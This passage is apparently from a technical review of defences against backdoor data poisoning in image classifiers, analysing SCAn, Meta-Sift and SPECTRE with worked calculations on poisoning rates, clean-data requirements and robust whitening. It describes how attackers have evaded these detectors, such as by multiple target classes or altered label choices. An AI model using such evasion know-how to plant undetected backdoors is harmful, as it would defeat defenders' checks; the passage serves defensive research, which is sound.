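Tang and colleagues describe spectral signatures as a special case of activation clustering that uses the first two principal directions, and conclude that it fails in the same way. They left out the results for lack of space. Their description is inaccurate because Tran and colleagues score samples along one direction and do not cluster them.

Even a failure on GTSRB would have been hard to interpret, because the poison made up nearly half of an average target class (calculated below), and Tamang found that the filter's scores were close to chance at that share. CIFAR-10 would have been a fairer test. Qi and colleagues later tested the filter on it with much less poison, and the filter removed some of the poison but left enough for the backdoor to survive.

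### The poisoning rates within the class

In the GTSRB comparison, Tang and colleagues planted 800 mislabelled images, which they give as 2% of the training set. An average class has 912 genuine images, so adding 800 made it about 47% poisoned (800 of 1,712). In any class with fewer than 800 genuine images, the poisoned images were the majority. On CIFAR-10, they added 1,000 images to a class of 5,000 genuine images, making it about 17% poisoned.

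These rates make detection much easier. By the rough limit in the previous section, SCAn can isolate the poison if the two groups are about 1.6 standard deviations apart at a poison rate of 47%, about 2.1 at 17%, and 8.0 at 1%. The limit is less reliable when the groups overlap as much as they do at the two higher rates, but it shows how much a higher poison rate can make up for a small separation.

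The comparison with clustering is still informative because both methods had to find the same poisoned samples. It supports the claim that whitening by a shared clean covariance can reveal a group that ordinary clustering misses. It provides little evidence about detection when an attacker plants 50 images in a class of 5,000.

The added images also enlarge the target class, and a larger class has a higher J even without poison. In the one-dimensional model of the previous section, adding 1,000 genuine images to a CIFAR-10 class would raise J by more than nine times its chance variation, so SCAn would flag the class. Real classes vary more than this model allows, but unless the program corrected for class size, part of SCAn's success on CIFAR-10 could have come from the size of the target class.

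The rates are harder to interpret for the objects and faces in the first experiment. Tang and colleagues give the poison as 2% of each training set, which is about 25,600 images for ILSVRC2012 and 80,400 for MegaFace. If all of them carried one target label, they would make up 95% of an average ILSVRC2012 class and almost all of a MegaFace class. SCAn could still flag such a class, because J does not depend on which of the two groups is poisoned, but the genuine images would be the smaller group. The ILSVRC2012 class would also be 21 times its usual size, so a J* orders of magnitude above the rest would be less impressive.

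### Testing inputs one at a time

SCAn can also check inputs to a finished network. The defender fits SCAn's model on clean images. When a new image arrives, the defender adds it to the class the network predicts, splits that class again and recomputes J*. The image counts as malicious if J* exceeds the threshold and the image falls in the group with fewer clean images.

On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, this variant had false positive rates below 0.5% at a 95% detection rate. Tang and colleagues tested it on 4,000 images, half of them malicious, and estimate that it needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect further ones.

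That number probably depends on how common triggered inputs are. A clean subset of 1,000 images contains only about 23 for each GTSRB class, so 50 attack images can quickly become a large share of the class. If triggered inputs were rare among thousands of ordinary ones, the defender might need many more.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, call this delay a severe drawback, because an intruder could get past an authentication system dozens of times before anyone noticed. In their timings, SCAn took 13.58 seconds per image, because it has to split the class again each time, while STRIP took 0.04 seconds. In their test on ordinary GTSRB backdoors, SCAn detected 88.0% of the malicious images, and 95.1% of the images it flagged were malicious. With equal numbers of clean and malicious images, that implies a false positive rate of about 4.5%, well above the 0.20%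 that Tang and colleagues reported at a higher detection rate. Their fixed threshold may account for some of the difference.

None of this affects training-set filtering, where the defender has all the samples from the start and tests each class once.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Ma and colleagues also rewrote the version of SCAn that tests classes and applied it to ordinary backdoors. Based on their published percentages, it found 165 of 172 target classes on GTSRB and raised six false alarms among 7,224 clean classes. On CIFAR-10, it found 37 of 40 target classes and raised four false alarms among 360 clean ones. These results are slightly worse than the original ones but broadly confirm them.

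SCAn did much worse against sample-specific backdoors, in which every image has its own trigger. It found 19 of 43 target classes on GTSRB and four of ten on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues argue that this is because SCAn compares only means, and the clean and poisoned images in a target class have similar means under this attack. They also found that about 60% of the features in a representation failed a test for normality, although SCAn assumes normal distributions. However, the attacker in these experiments trains a trigger generator together with the network, which requires more control than supplying data.

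The source-specific result has been harder to reproduce. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the same numbers of mislabelled and cover images, and SCAn failed to identify the target class. It failed again on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. Poison made up roughly 30% of the target class in both, so a shortage of poison is an unlikely explanation.

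They used a different network and gave SCAn only 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10, compared with the 1,000 that Tang and colleagues used. In the same study, SCAn also missed an ordinary patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with about 9% of the target class poisoned, so the cover images were probably not the only difficulty. Qi and colleagues, however, found that SCAn removed all the source-specific poison from CIFAR-10, with only 150 poisoned images. The studies differ in too many ways to show which condition SCAn needs, but they do show that the 0% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to every network and clean subset.

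### Other attacks, and attempts to evade SCAn

Tang and colleagues tried two other kinds of poison. The first used a blended trigger, a faint picture spread over the whole image. SCAn detected it, but missed a similar trigger when Qi and colleagues used far less poison.

The second was feature-collision poison, known as Poison Frogs. The attacker slightly alters an image so that its representation resembles that of an image from another class, though a person would still recognise the original object. Tang and colleagues put 70 such images into the dog class of a data set with only dogs and fish. J* is uninformative with two classes, so they compared J instead. The dogs had a much higher J than the fish, which Tang and colleagues count as a successful detection. But dogs may vary more than fish, so a comparison with the same dog class before poisoning would be more convincing.

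They also considered an attacker who knows about SCAn and wants to estimate its covariance matrix, S_var, by training a copy of the network. They trained 100 networks on GTSRB, changing only the random starting values. The difference between any two networks' matrices was about as large as the matrices themselves, so a copy gives a poor estimate.

This protection is limited because an attacker may not need to estimate the covariance matrix of the defender's network. Two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons can have very different covariance matrices, but they give the same Mahalanobis distances and the same J. An attacker might therefore find a trigger that gives a low J on most networks.

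In the last experiment, Tang and colleagues searched for such a trigger directly. In each round, they poisoned the training set, trained a network, computed J* and adjusted the trigger to try to lower J*. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on a machine with two graphics processors, J* had not fallen.

The trigger's size had hardly changed either, so the search may have explored only a small part of the possibilities. J* also varies between training runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a small adjustment has helped. The search changed only the trigger's appearance, whereas Qi and colleagues later evaded SCAn by also changing which marked images kept their correct labels.

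## How much trusted clean data is needed, and where it comes from

SCAn compares the gap between two groups in a class with the ordinary spread within a group. The defender estimates that spread from the trusted clean subset, because poison makes a class look wider along the direction that separates the two groups.

### A covariance that includes the poison

In the invented class from the first section, 100 of the 1,000 samples are poisoned and lie six standard deviations from the rest along the second number. With the genuine variances, isolating the poison gives J = 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 3,240, while cutting a clean class in half gives 637.

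Now suppose the defender computes the variances from the whole class. The poison raises the second variance to 4.24, and J falls to 764. Cutting the class in half along the first number, which is unrelated to the poison, still gives about 637. A larger shift barely helps because it also raises the variance the defender divides by, so J can never exceed 1,000, the number of samples.

SCAn partly avoids this problem even when its clean subset is impure, because all classes share one covariance. If ten equally sized classes contribute to that covariance and only one contains this poison, the second variance is 1.32 and J is about 2,450. The loss is greater when there are few classes, or when many classes contain poison that shifts samples in the same direction.

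### From 18% of the data down to 0.3%

Tang and colleagues used a random 10% of the images as the clean subset in their first tests on signs, objects and faces. They then tried smaller clean subsets on a training set with 2% mislabelled images and 1% cover images, and found that 0.3% was still enough to distinguish the target class from the others.

The number of clean images has to be large compared with the length of a representation, which is 512 in the GTSRB network, so a percentage is an awkward way to state the requirement. For example, 0.3% is about 118 images on GTSRB, or fewer than three per class, but about 3,800 on the much larger ILSVRC2012.

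Random matrix theory gives a rough idea of how accurately a defender can estimate the covariance. The table shows the lowest and highest variances that a defender would typically estimate in any direction on GTSRB, assuming the representations follow a normal distribution with a true variance of 1 in every direction.

| Clean subset | Images | Average per class | Lowest to highest estimated variance |
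|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of the training set | 7,058 | 164 | 0.53 to 1.6 |
| 10% of the training set | 3,921 | 91 | 0.41 to 1.9 |
| 1,000 test images | 1,000 | 23 | 0.08 to 2.9 |
| 1% of the training set | 392 | 9 | 0 to 4.6 |
| 0.3% of the training set | 118 | 3 | 0 to 9.5 |

With 1,000 images, the estimated variance in the worst direction is about a twelfth of the true value, so whitening would make squared distances in that direction about twelve times too large. SCAn still raised almost no false alarms with a subset of this size. One reason may be that every class shares the error, so comparing the classes cancels some of it. The target classes also contained a lot of poison, which may be detectable even with a rough covariance estimate.

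In the last two rows, the covariance matrix has no inverse. A matrix estimated from 118 vectors has zero variance in at least 394 of the 512 directions, so SCAn's formulas would divide by zero. Tang and colleagues use the inverse in their equations but don't mention regularisation, which adjusts such a matrix to make it invertible.

One common adjustment, the pseudo-inverse, ignores the directions without variance, so the defender would miss any shift that lies entirely within them. Another adds a small constant to every variance, which keeps those directions but makes even ordinary variation in them count as a huge distance. With 118 images, the choice affects most of the space, so the 0.3% result is hard to interpret without knowing which adjustment SCAn used.

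When Yang, Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 300 clean images, it failed. Those images were 0.6% of the training set, twice the smallest share that Tang and colleagues reported as sufficient. Other differences may explain the failure, but a defender should not treat 0.3% as a general minimum.

### Poison inside the clean subset

Tang and colleagues also tested impure subsets, replacing 1% to 25% of the images in each class with infected ones. SCAn still worked when 17% of the images were infected.

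That tolerance probably depends on how much poison the training set contains. Consider the worst case, in which the infected images lie in the same direction from the genuine ones in every class. At 17%, they add 0.17 × 0.83 × Δ², or 0.141Δ², to the shared variance in that direction. If the clean variance is 1, the J for isolating the poison in the target class, divided by the number of samples, is

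J/n = ε(1 − ε)Δ² / (1 + 0.141Δ²)

As the separation Δ grows, this approaches ε(1 − ε)/0.141. With 2% of GTSRB mislabelled, poison makes up about 47% of an average target class, and the limit is 1.77, well above the 0.64 for a clean class. With a within-class poisoning rate of 5%, the limit is 0.34, and SCAn could not isolate the poison at any separation. Shifts in different directions would do less damage, so the 17% figure could hold more widely. But an experiment with so much poison in the target class cannot show that.

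### Several target classes at once

An attacker can also plant several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. SCAn flags classes whose J is unusually high, and a high J becomes less unusual as more classes have one.

Tang and colleagues tested this with triggers of one shape in different colours. With 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss target classes when there were eight triggers. On GTSRB, 18% clean data was enough to handle 21 target classes out of 43.

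More target classes make the task harder because they raise both the median J value and the MAD (the median distance from that median), which SCAn uses to set its threshold. Suppose the J values of the clean classes follow a normal distribution and those of the target classes are far higher. With one target class among 43, a class must lie about 7.4 standard deviations above the clean average to pass the threshold. With eight target classes, it must lie about 10 standard deviations above. With 21, the median is the highest clean value and the MAD is the whole range of clean values, so it must lie about 44 above.

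More clean data can help the target classes meet this requirement, because a more accurate covariance makes it easier to isolate the poison and removes some of the accidental differences between clean classes. It cannot help once more than half the classes are infected, because the median is then the value of an infected class. For example, if five classes have J values of 600, 620, 1,700, 1,710 and 1,730, and only the first two are clean, the median is 1,700 and the MAD is 30. The clean classes have J* values of about 25 and 24, while no infected class exceeds 0.7, so SCAn would flag both clean classes and miss all three infected ones. A defender who considered only classes above the median would flag none.

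Tang and colleagues reply that such an attack is easier to notice. When they targeted more than half the classes of ILSVRC2012, the network's ordinary accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the share of triggered images it misclassified as the attacker intended fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. But a defender can notice the loss of accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect, and an attack that succeeds more than half the time is still serious. An attacker also needs far fewer backdoors when there are only a few classes.

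### Why the subset must resemble the training data

A clean subset can still give the wrong covariance. Suppose half the photographs in every class show signs by day and half by night, and the two groups lie four standard deviations apart. A class of 1,000 also contains 10% poison, which lies six standard deviations away in another direction.

If the clean subset contains only daytime photographs, its covariance leaves out the difference between day and night. Splitting any class into day and night then gives a J of 1,000 × 0.25 × 16, or 4,000, while isolating the poison gives only 3,240. SCAn would therefore split the target class into day and night, like every other class, and miss the poison. If the subset contains both kinds of photograph, the variance along the day-night direction is 5 instead of 1, and that split gives a J of only 800, so SCAn would isolate the poison instead.

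Another problem arises when only one class contains night photographs. If the clean subset has only daytime photographs, that class gets a J of 4,000, compared with about 637 for the other clean classes, and SCAn raises a false alarm. With ten classes, adding night photographs to the subset would only lower J to about 2,860, because the shared covariance averages them with all the classes that have none. The face classes with both baby and adult pictures were a milder case of the same problem.

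It can be hard to find data that is free of poison and also varies in the same way as the training data. Tang and colleagues assume that the model's provider supplies a small clean set for testing, which is reasonable if the provider collected it separately. But developers often create a test set by holding back a random part of the data they collected, and if that data is poisoned, the test set will contain poison at about the same rate. Images from a separate, trusted source are less likely to contain poison, but they may come from different cameras or places and so vary differently from the training images.

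Networks often cluster their training images more tightly than new ones, so a covariance estimated from held-out images may be too wide for the training set. If the extra spread is the same in every direction and class, it divides every J by the same factor and J* does not change. If it is larger in the direction of the poison, SCAn becomes less sensitive.

### Choosing clean images by hand or by score

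A defender whose data all comes from untrusted sources has to find a clean subset within it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, first measured what happens when this selection goes wrong by putting a few poisoned samples into the supposedly clean data used by five defences.

| Defence | What the figure measures | Result with a pure subset | Poison added | Result with an impure subset |
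|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images detected | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD | AUROC for finding backdoored networks | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy despite false labels | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

SCAn was not among them, and it may be less fragile because it uses the subset only to estimate an average spread, so one bad image has little influence. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU retrain the network on images from the subset, so a poisoned image there can reintroduce the backdoor.

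Zeng and colleagues then tested whether people could select the clean images. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each attack, with 10% of each set poisoned. Three people inspected each set, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

The inspectors missed 8.3% of the images that had only a false label, and an average of 10.8% of those that had both a trigger and a false label. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images. If an inspector accepted every image that looked clean, a set with triggers and false labels would still contain about 1.3% poison after inspection, more than the 0.8% that made I-BAU fail.

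When attackers had altered the images but left the labels correct, the inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images. The accepted images would then be about 9.5% poisoned, hardly better than the original 10%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might notice more in larger images, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that.

Automated scores did no better overall. Zeng and colleagues tried five, including the spectral-signature score, and kept the 100 least suspicious images in each CIFAR-10 class. They tested each score against 12 attacks, and only one of the 60 combinations produced a subset without poison. Several did worse than random selection. When a third of the target class carried a patch trigger, about 24% of the images selected from that class for their low spectral scores were still poisoned.

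A score can be useful for removing suspicious samples but poor for finding safe ones, because the images nearest the class mean can be clean or poisoned.

### How Meta-Sift finds a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023, to solve this selection problem. They reasoned that a network trained only on clean samples should predict the labels of poisoned samples badly. The defender therefore looks for the split of the data where a network trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to each sample's label.

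For example, an attacker might put stickers on stop signs and label them as speed-limit signs. A network trained without these images might give the speed-limit label a probability of 1% on them, a loss of 4.6. If some of them were in the part used for training, the network might learn the trigger and give that label a probability of 95% on the others, a loss of only 0.05. Leaving out genuine speed-limit signs would not raise the loss much either, because the network could learn to recognise them from the remaining ones. The loss on the images left out is therefore highest when the defender leaves out all the poison.

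In symbols, B is the part used for training, z is a sample with its label, L is the loss and θ stands for the network's parameters. The defender seeks the B that maximises

Σ L(θ*(B), zᵢ), summed over the samples outside B,

where θ*(B) are the parameters that minimise the loss on B. This is a bilevel optimisation, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The defender must also keep the same number of samples from each class in B, and at least a share 1 − ε of the data overall, where ε is here an upper bound on the poisoned share of the whole data set. By default it is one half. The size limit matters because a network trained only on poison could also have a high loss on clean samples.

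Training a network for every possible division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1. A second network with 100 nodes computes this weight from the sample's loss.

1. Train the classifier on all the data for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Take a small batch of samples and make a trial update to the classifier, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weight network to increase the total of (1 − weight) × loss, so that samples with a high loss tend to receive low weights.
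4. Update the classifier with the new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the second pass through the data is complete.

The published update in step 3 appears to have the wrong sign, because it subtracts the gradient, which would reduce the total. The method deliberately stops after one pass of updates so that most weights stay high, which keeps most samples in the training part without a separate constraint.

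The defender usually trains five such pairs of networks from different random starts. Each pair scores a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred copy of every image. The defender averages the five scores and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, one pair could select 1,550 images before the first poisoned one, and five pairs could select 5,170. Using ten pairs instead of five added only 160 more.

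### Results, and the majority assumption

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 poison-free images under all 12 CIFAR-10 attacks, and under every attack tested on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it took about 500 seconds, while training the network that the spectral score requires took more than 5,400. It also selected only clean images when Zeng and colleagues reduced the within-class poisoning rate to 1% for some attacks, and when they raised it to 40%.

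Subsets chosen by Meta-Sift worked about as well as trusted data in the other defences. Attack success after repair was 16.4% for Neural Cleanse and 10.7% for I-BAU, slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images. With images drawn at random from the poisoned data, it was 62.7% for Neural Cleanse and 96.6% for I-BAU.

The method failed when Zeng and colleagues poisoned half the samples, and about 12% to 32% of the images it selected were poisoned, depending on the attack. They consider this much poisoning unlikely in practice because an attacker would have to control half the data. That is true of attacks on every class, but an attacker with a single target class needs only enough samples to outnumber the genuine ones in that class. In the GTSRB tests, the 800 mislabelled images were only 2% of the training set but outnumbered the genuine ones in the smaller classes.

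Zeng and colleagues also tried to evade Meta-Sift by altering poisoned images, in one test so that they had a low loss on a clean network and in another so that pairs of already trained networks gave them high weights. Newly trained pairs still selected only clean images. This is good evidence that Meta-Sift resists such evasion for the patch trigger, which still worked on about 90% of triggered images after the changes. The evidence is weaker for another attack, Narcissus, because the changes had cut its success rate from 100% to below 10%.

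Even a subset with no poisoned samples may not suit SCAn. Meta-Sift tends to select images whose loss is low and stays low after cropping or blurring, so it may favour typical examples and leave out rare but genuine ones. SCAn would then underestimate how much clean samples vary. In one dimension, keeping only the middle half of a bell curve reduces its variance to about a seventh. If every class narrowed in the same way, the comparison between classes would cancel much of the error, but a class with many unusual examples could still cause a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues did not test SCAn with these subsets, so a defender should check how varied they are before using them.

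### Using fewer clean samples, or none

Some recent methods need far less clean data because they do not estimate a full covariance. *TED++* (2025) estimates a narrow region around the clean samples of each class in successive layers of a network, and checks for samples outside it. It detected backdoors almost perfectly with five held-out examples per class, or 50 images for CIFAR-10. However, such a small set can easily contain no examples of a rare subgroup.

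Other methods use the suspect data as their own reference. Documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, describes a detector that compares each sample with its nearest neighbours (16 in the example) in a random batch. If 1% of a batch of 1,000 is poisoned, only nine other samples are poisoned for any given poisoned sample, so at least seven of its 16 neighbours are clean. At 10%, all 16 could be poisoned, and the sample might look normal. The user can supply a separate reference set instead, but this again requires clean data.

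A defender can also separate the data during training. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, 2023) keeps a clean pool and a polluted pool and updates both as the network learns. SPECTRE uses a robust estimate of the covariance instead of a clean subset.

The table below compares what the main methods require. A method that needs no clean data usually needs a limit on the amount of poison instead.

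| Method | Trusted clean data | Upper bound on the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | None | A number of images, which sets how many to remove |
| Activation clustering, size rule | None | A share of the class |
| Activation clustering, retraining rule | None | None |
| SCAn | Enough to estimate the shared covariance | None within a class, but fewer than half the classes may be infected |
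| SPECTRE | None | A number of images, which sets how many to remove |
| Meta-Sift | None | Less than half of each class |

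## SPECTRE and robust whitening

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned class itself, instead of using a trusted clean subset as SCAn does. It makes this estimate with methods from robust statistics, which are designed to limit the influence of a minority of bad samples.

### Whitening as amplification

This example uses the invented two-number class from the first section, with clean variances of 100 and 1, but now only 2% of the samples are poisoned, and they lie 10 away from the clean ones along the second number.

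The poison adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 10² = 1.96 to the second variance, by the mixture formula. The table shows the variances of the whole class before and after whitening.

| Covariance used for whitening | Variance of the first number | Variance of the second number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.96 |
| Clean samples | 1 | 2.96 |
| Whole class | 1 | 1 |

As before, the second number becomes the principal direction only when the samples are whitened with the clean covariance. In that direction, the mean of the poisoned samples lies 9.8 from the class mean, and the mean of the clean samples lies 0.2 from it. Each group has a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold near 5 separates almost all the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

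The estimate of the clean covariance does not have to be exact. If the defender estimated the clean variance of the second number as 1.5 instead of 1, that number's whitened variance would be 1.97, which is still the largest.

Hayase and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, the two groups were indistinguishable along the top two principal directions of the target class but far apart in another plane, where the class varied much less.

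### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

Extreme values have little effect on a median, but its high-dimensional counterparts are hard to compute, and the usual shortcuts become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster method, which SPECTRE uses.

A small group of samples cannot move the mean far without also inflating the variance, and the method relies on this. To move the mean by s, a fraction ε of the samples must lie about s/ε away, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. In the example, the poison moves the mean of the second number by only 0.2 but almost triples its variance.

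If the defender knows the clean covariance and needs only the mean, they find the direction of greatest variance and check whether that variance is larger than clean data would produce. If it is, they project the samples onto that direction, remove those so far out that a bell curve would contain very few of them, and start again. The removed samples are mostly poison, because the poison causes most of the excess variance. In the example, the poisoned samples are 2% of the class but contribute about two-thirds of the variance of the second number.

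Some versions reduce the weight of suspicious samples instead of removing them. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) lower the weights of high-scoring samples in each round and prove that the outliers lose more total weight than the genuine samples do.

Estimating the covariance is harder, because the defender does not know how large the clean variance should be. A variance of 2.96 could be ordinary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that this problem reduces to estimating the mean of a more complicated variable. A covariance is an average of products of coordinates, so the defender can filter those products in the same way. The check then uses fourth powers of the data, which in a normal distribution with a mean of zero always average three times the square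 of the variance.

To remove the unknown mean, the defender pairs up the samples, subtracts one sample in each pair from the other and divides by √2, which leaves the covariance unchanged. In the example, the average fourth power of these differences is 30,000 for the first number, exactly what a bell curve with a variance of 100 would give. For the second number it is about 113, while a bell curve with a variance of 2.96 would give about 26. The filter therefore removes outliers along the second number, even though the first has a far larger variance. The variance of the second number then falls to about 1, and its average fourth power to about 3.

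This test can mistake rare genuine samples for contamination. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial points to genetic data from nearly 1,400 Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Their filter recovered the map but also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four samples. If this happened in SPECTRE, the estimated covariance would leave out a rare subgroup's variation, and whitening would exaggerate that variation.

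The theorem for covariances also requires many samples, on the order of d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion samples, more than a million times the size of a CIFAR-10 class. Even 20 dimensions would require about 160,000. In practice, far fewer can be enough. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 5% noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues used 20,000 samples, and their estimate was almost as accurate as one computed from the clean samples alone.

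### The steps of SPECTRE

SPECTRE follows the common procedure of training a network, filtering the data and retraining. Within a given class, the filter has five steps:

1. Subtract the class mean and keep only the k principal directions.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance robustly in these k dimensions.
3. Whiten all the samples with these estimates.
4. Give each sample a quantum entropy (QUE) score.
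5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

The choice of k matters because the first step keeps the directions of greatest variance, while the poison may lie in a direction of low variance. In the two-number example, k = 1 would discard the only direction that contains the poison. If k is too large, the robust estimate can fail because there are too few samples and the clean data may have heavy tails in the low-variance directions. Hayase and colleagues found one attack in which k had to be at most 55 and another in which it had to be at least 85.

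SPECTRE therefore tries each k up to a maximum. For each k, it runs the steps above, computes the covariance of the remaining samples, whitens the whole class with it (including the removed samples) and averages the QUE scores. If the removed samples were the poison, the covariance comes from clean samples and the poison scores very highly, which raises the average. SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average.

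| Choice of k | Average removal rate | Lowest removal rate in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k, chosen with knowledge of the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

To find the target class, the defender repeats this search in every class and picks the one with the highest average score. This identified the right class in all attacks that succeeded more than 33% of the time. Knowing the class greatly reduces the number of images removed, because SPECTRE removes them from only one class, while spectral signatures removes them from every class. But the search always picks one class, so it does not test whether the data set is poisoned. If an attacker had used several target classes, it would leave all but one untouched.

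### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, poison may stand out in one direction or in several. The QUE score takes account of all of them but gives more weight to those with more variance. For a whitened sample h̃ᵢ, it is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened samples around the estimated clean mean, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The matrix exponential keeps the principal directions of Σ̃ and gives a direction with variance λ the weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)). The score is therefore a weighted average of the squared distances along these directions.

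When α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of the vector divided by k. As α grows towards infinity, the score approaches the squared projection onto the principal direction, which is the score spectral signatures uses. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which Dong and colleagues had recommended as a rule of thumb.

Suppose there are 50 directions, and the poison raises the variance in only one of them. With α = 0, that direction receives 2% of the total weight. With α = 4, its weight is e⁴, or about 55, compared with 1 for each of the others, so it receives about 53%. If the poison also raised the variance in a second direction by half as much, that direction would have a weight of e², or about 7, whereas a score based on the principal direction alone would give it no weight.

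The normalised weights maximise α times the average variance plus an entropy, which is higher when the weight is spread over more directions. For matrices, this is the entropy used in quantum physics, which is where the name comes from.

SPECTRE's formula divides by ‖Σ̃‖ − 1, whereas the original divides by ‖Σ̃‖. If the poison raises the largest variance only from 1 to 1.2, the original formula gives that direction about twice the weight of the others, while SPECTRE's gives it 55 times the weight. This helps when the poison has only a weak effect on the variance, but it gives the same extra weight to a direction that has the largest variance by chance.

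Dong and colleagues had tested their score on a problem close to backdoor detection. They set one pixel to a fixed value in 500 CIFAR-10 images, mixed these with about 4,500 unaltered ones, and tried to find the altered images from the raw pixels. They whitened the data with the covariance of about 5,000 fresh images. SPECTRE uses the robust estimate instead of fresh images.

The next table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal for different values of α. In the attacks with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image carries one of the pixels, which spreads the poison over more directions. Each triggered test image carries all of them.

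| Attack | Poisoned images | Left with α = 0 | Left with α = 4 | Left with α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the attack with 500 images, the poisoned samples varied widely in many directions, and the principal direction was 36 degrees away from the line joining the two means. Length worked better than the principal direction in that case. With 62 images, the poison stood out in only one direction, and length diluted that signal by including all the other directions.

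### Results against spectral signatures and clustering

In the main experiments, Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with "deer" as the target class. Besides the pixel triggers, they tested a faint wave pattern across the whole image and two kinds of clean-label attack. In both kinds, the attacker poisoned images of deer by making them harder to recognise, with either small perturbations or a generative network, and then marking their corners.

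All three defences removed the same number of images from the target class, so spectral signatures benefited from SPECTRE's search for that class. For clustering, the researchers used the true poison labels to pick the cluster with more poison, then removed images from it at random. Knowing the right cluster helps, but random removal leaves poison behind when the cluster also contains many clean images.

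| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success without defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
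| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Clean label, small perturbations | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Clean label, small perturbations | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Clean label, generative network | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Clean label, generative network | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |

After SPECTRE, no pixel or wave attack on deer with at least 62 poisoned images succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. The researchers did not retrain after the clean-label attacks, so only the removal counts are available for those.

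Spectral signatures did much worse here than in its original tests, where it found all 250 poisoned images in an attack on the deer class. Hayase and colleagues trained with random flips and shifts, which Tran and colleagues had switched off. Their network had also learned the trigger less well, with an attack success of 89.0% compared with 99.3% in the original tests. With 125 images poisoned using a one-pixel trigger, the filter discarded only clean deer, and attack success after retraining rose to 83.4%. Part of that rise may be chance, since Hayase and colleagues trained only one network per condition.

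In the deer class, SPECTRE failed only against attacks that were already weak. With 31 poisoned images, about 0.6% of the class, it removed at least 25 in five of eight attacks and none in the other three, which succeeded at most 5.7% of the time. With 15 poisoned images it found none, but no attack of that size succeeded more than 1.8% of the time.

The researchers also tested SPECTRE with its whitening step removed or changed. Of 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the covariance of the whole class, and 124 when it used the robust covariance. Of 500 images poisoned with a wave pattern, it removed 19, 421 and 493, respectively.

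Whitening with the covariance of the whole class makes the variance equal in every direction, but individual poisoned samples can still be unusually long vectors, which may explain the 421. In the two-number example, the mean of the poisoned samples would lie 5.7 from the class mean, while a typical clean sample would lie between 1 and 2 from it. In many dimensions, ordinary variation in the other directions can hide this difference, which may be why the method found so few of the 125 one-pixel images.

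### Where SPECTRE fails, and what it has to know

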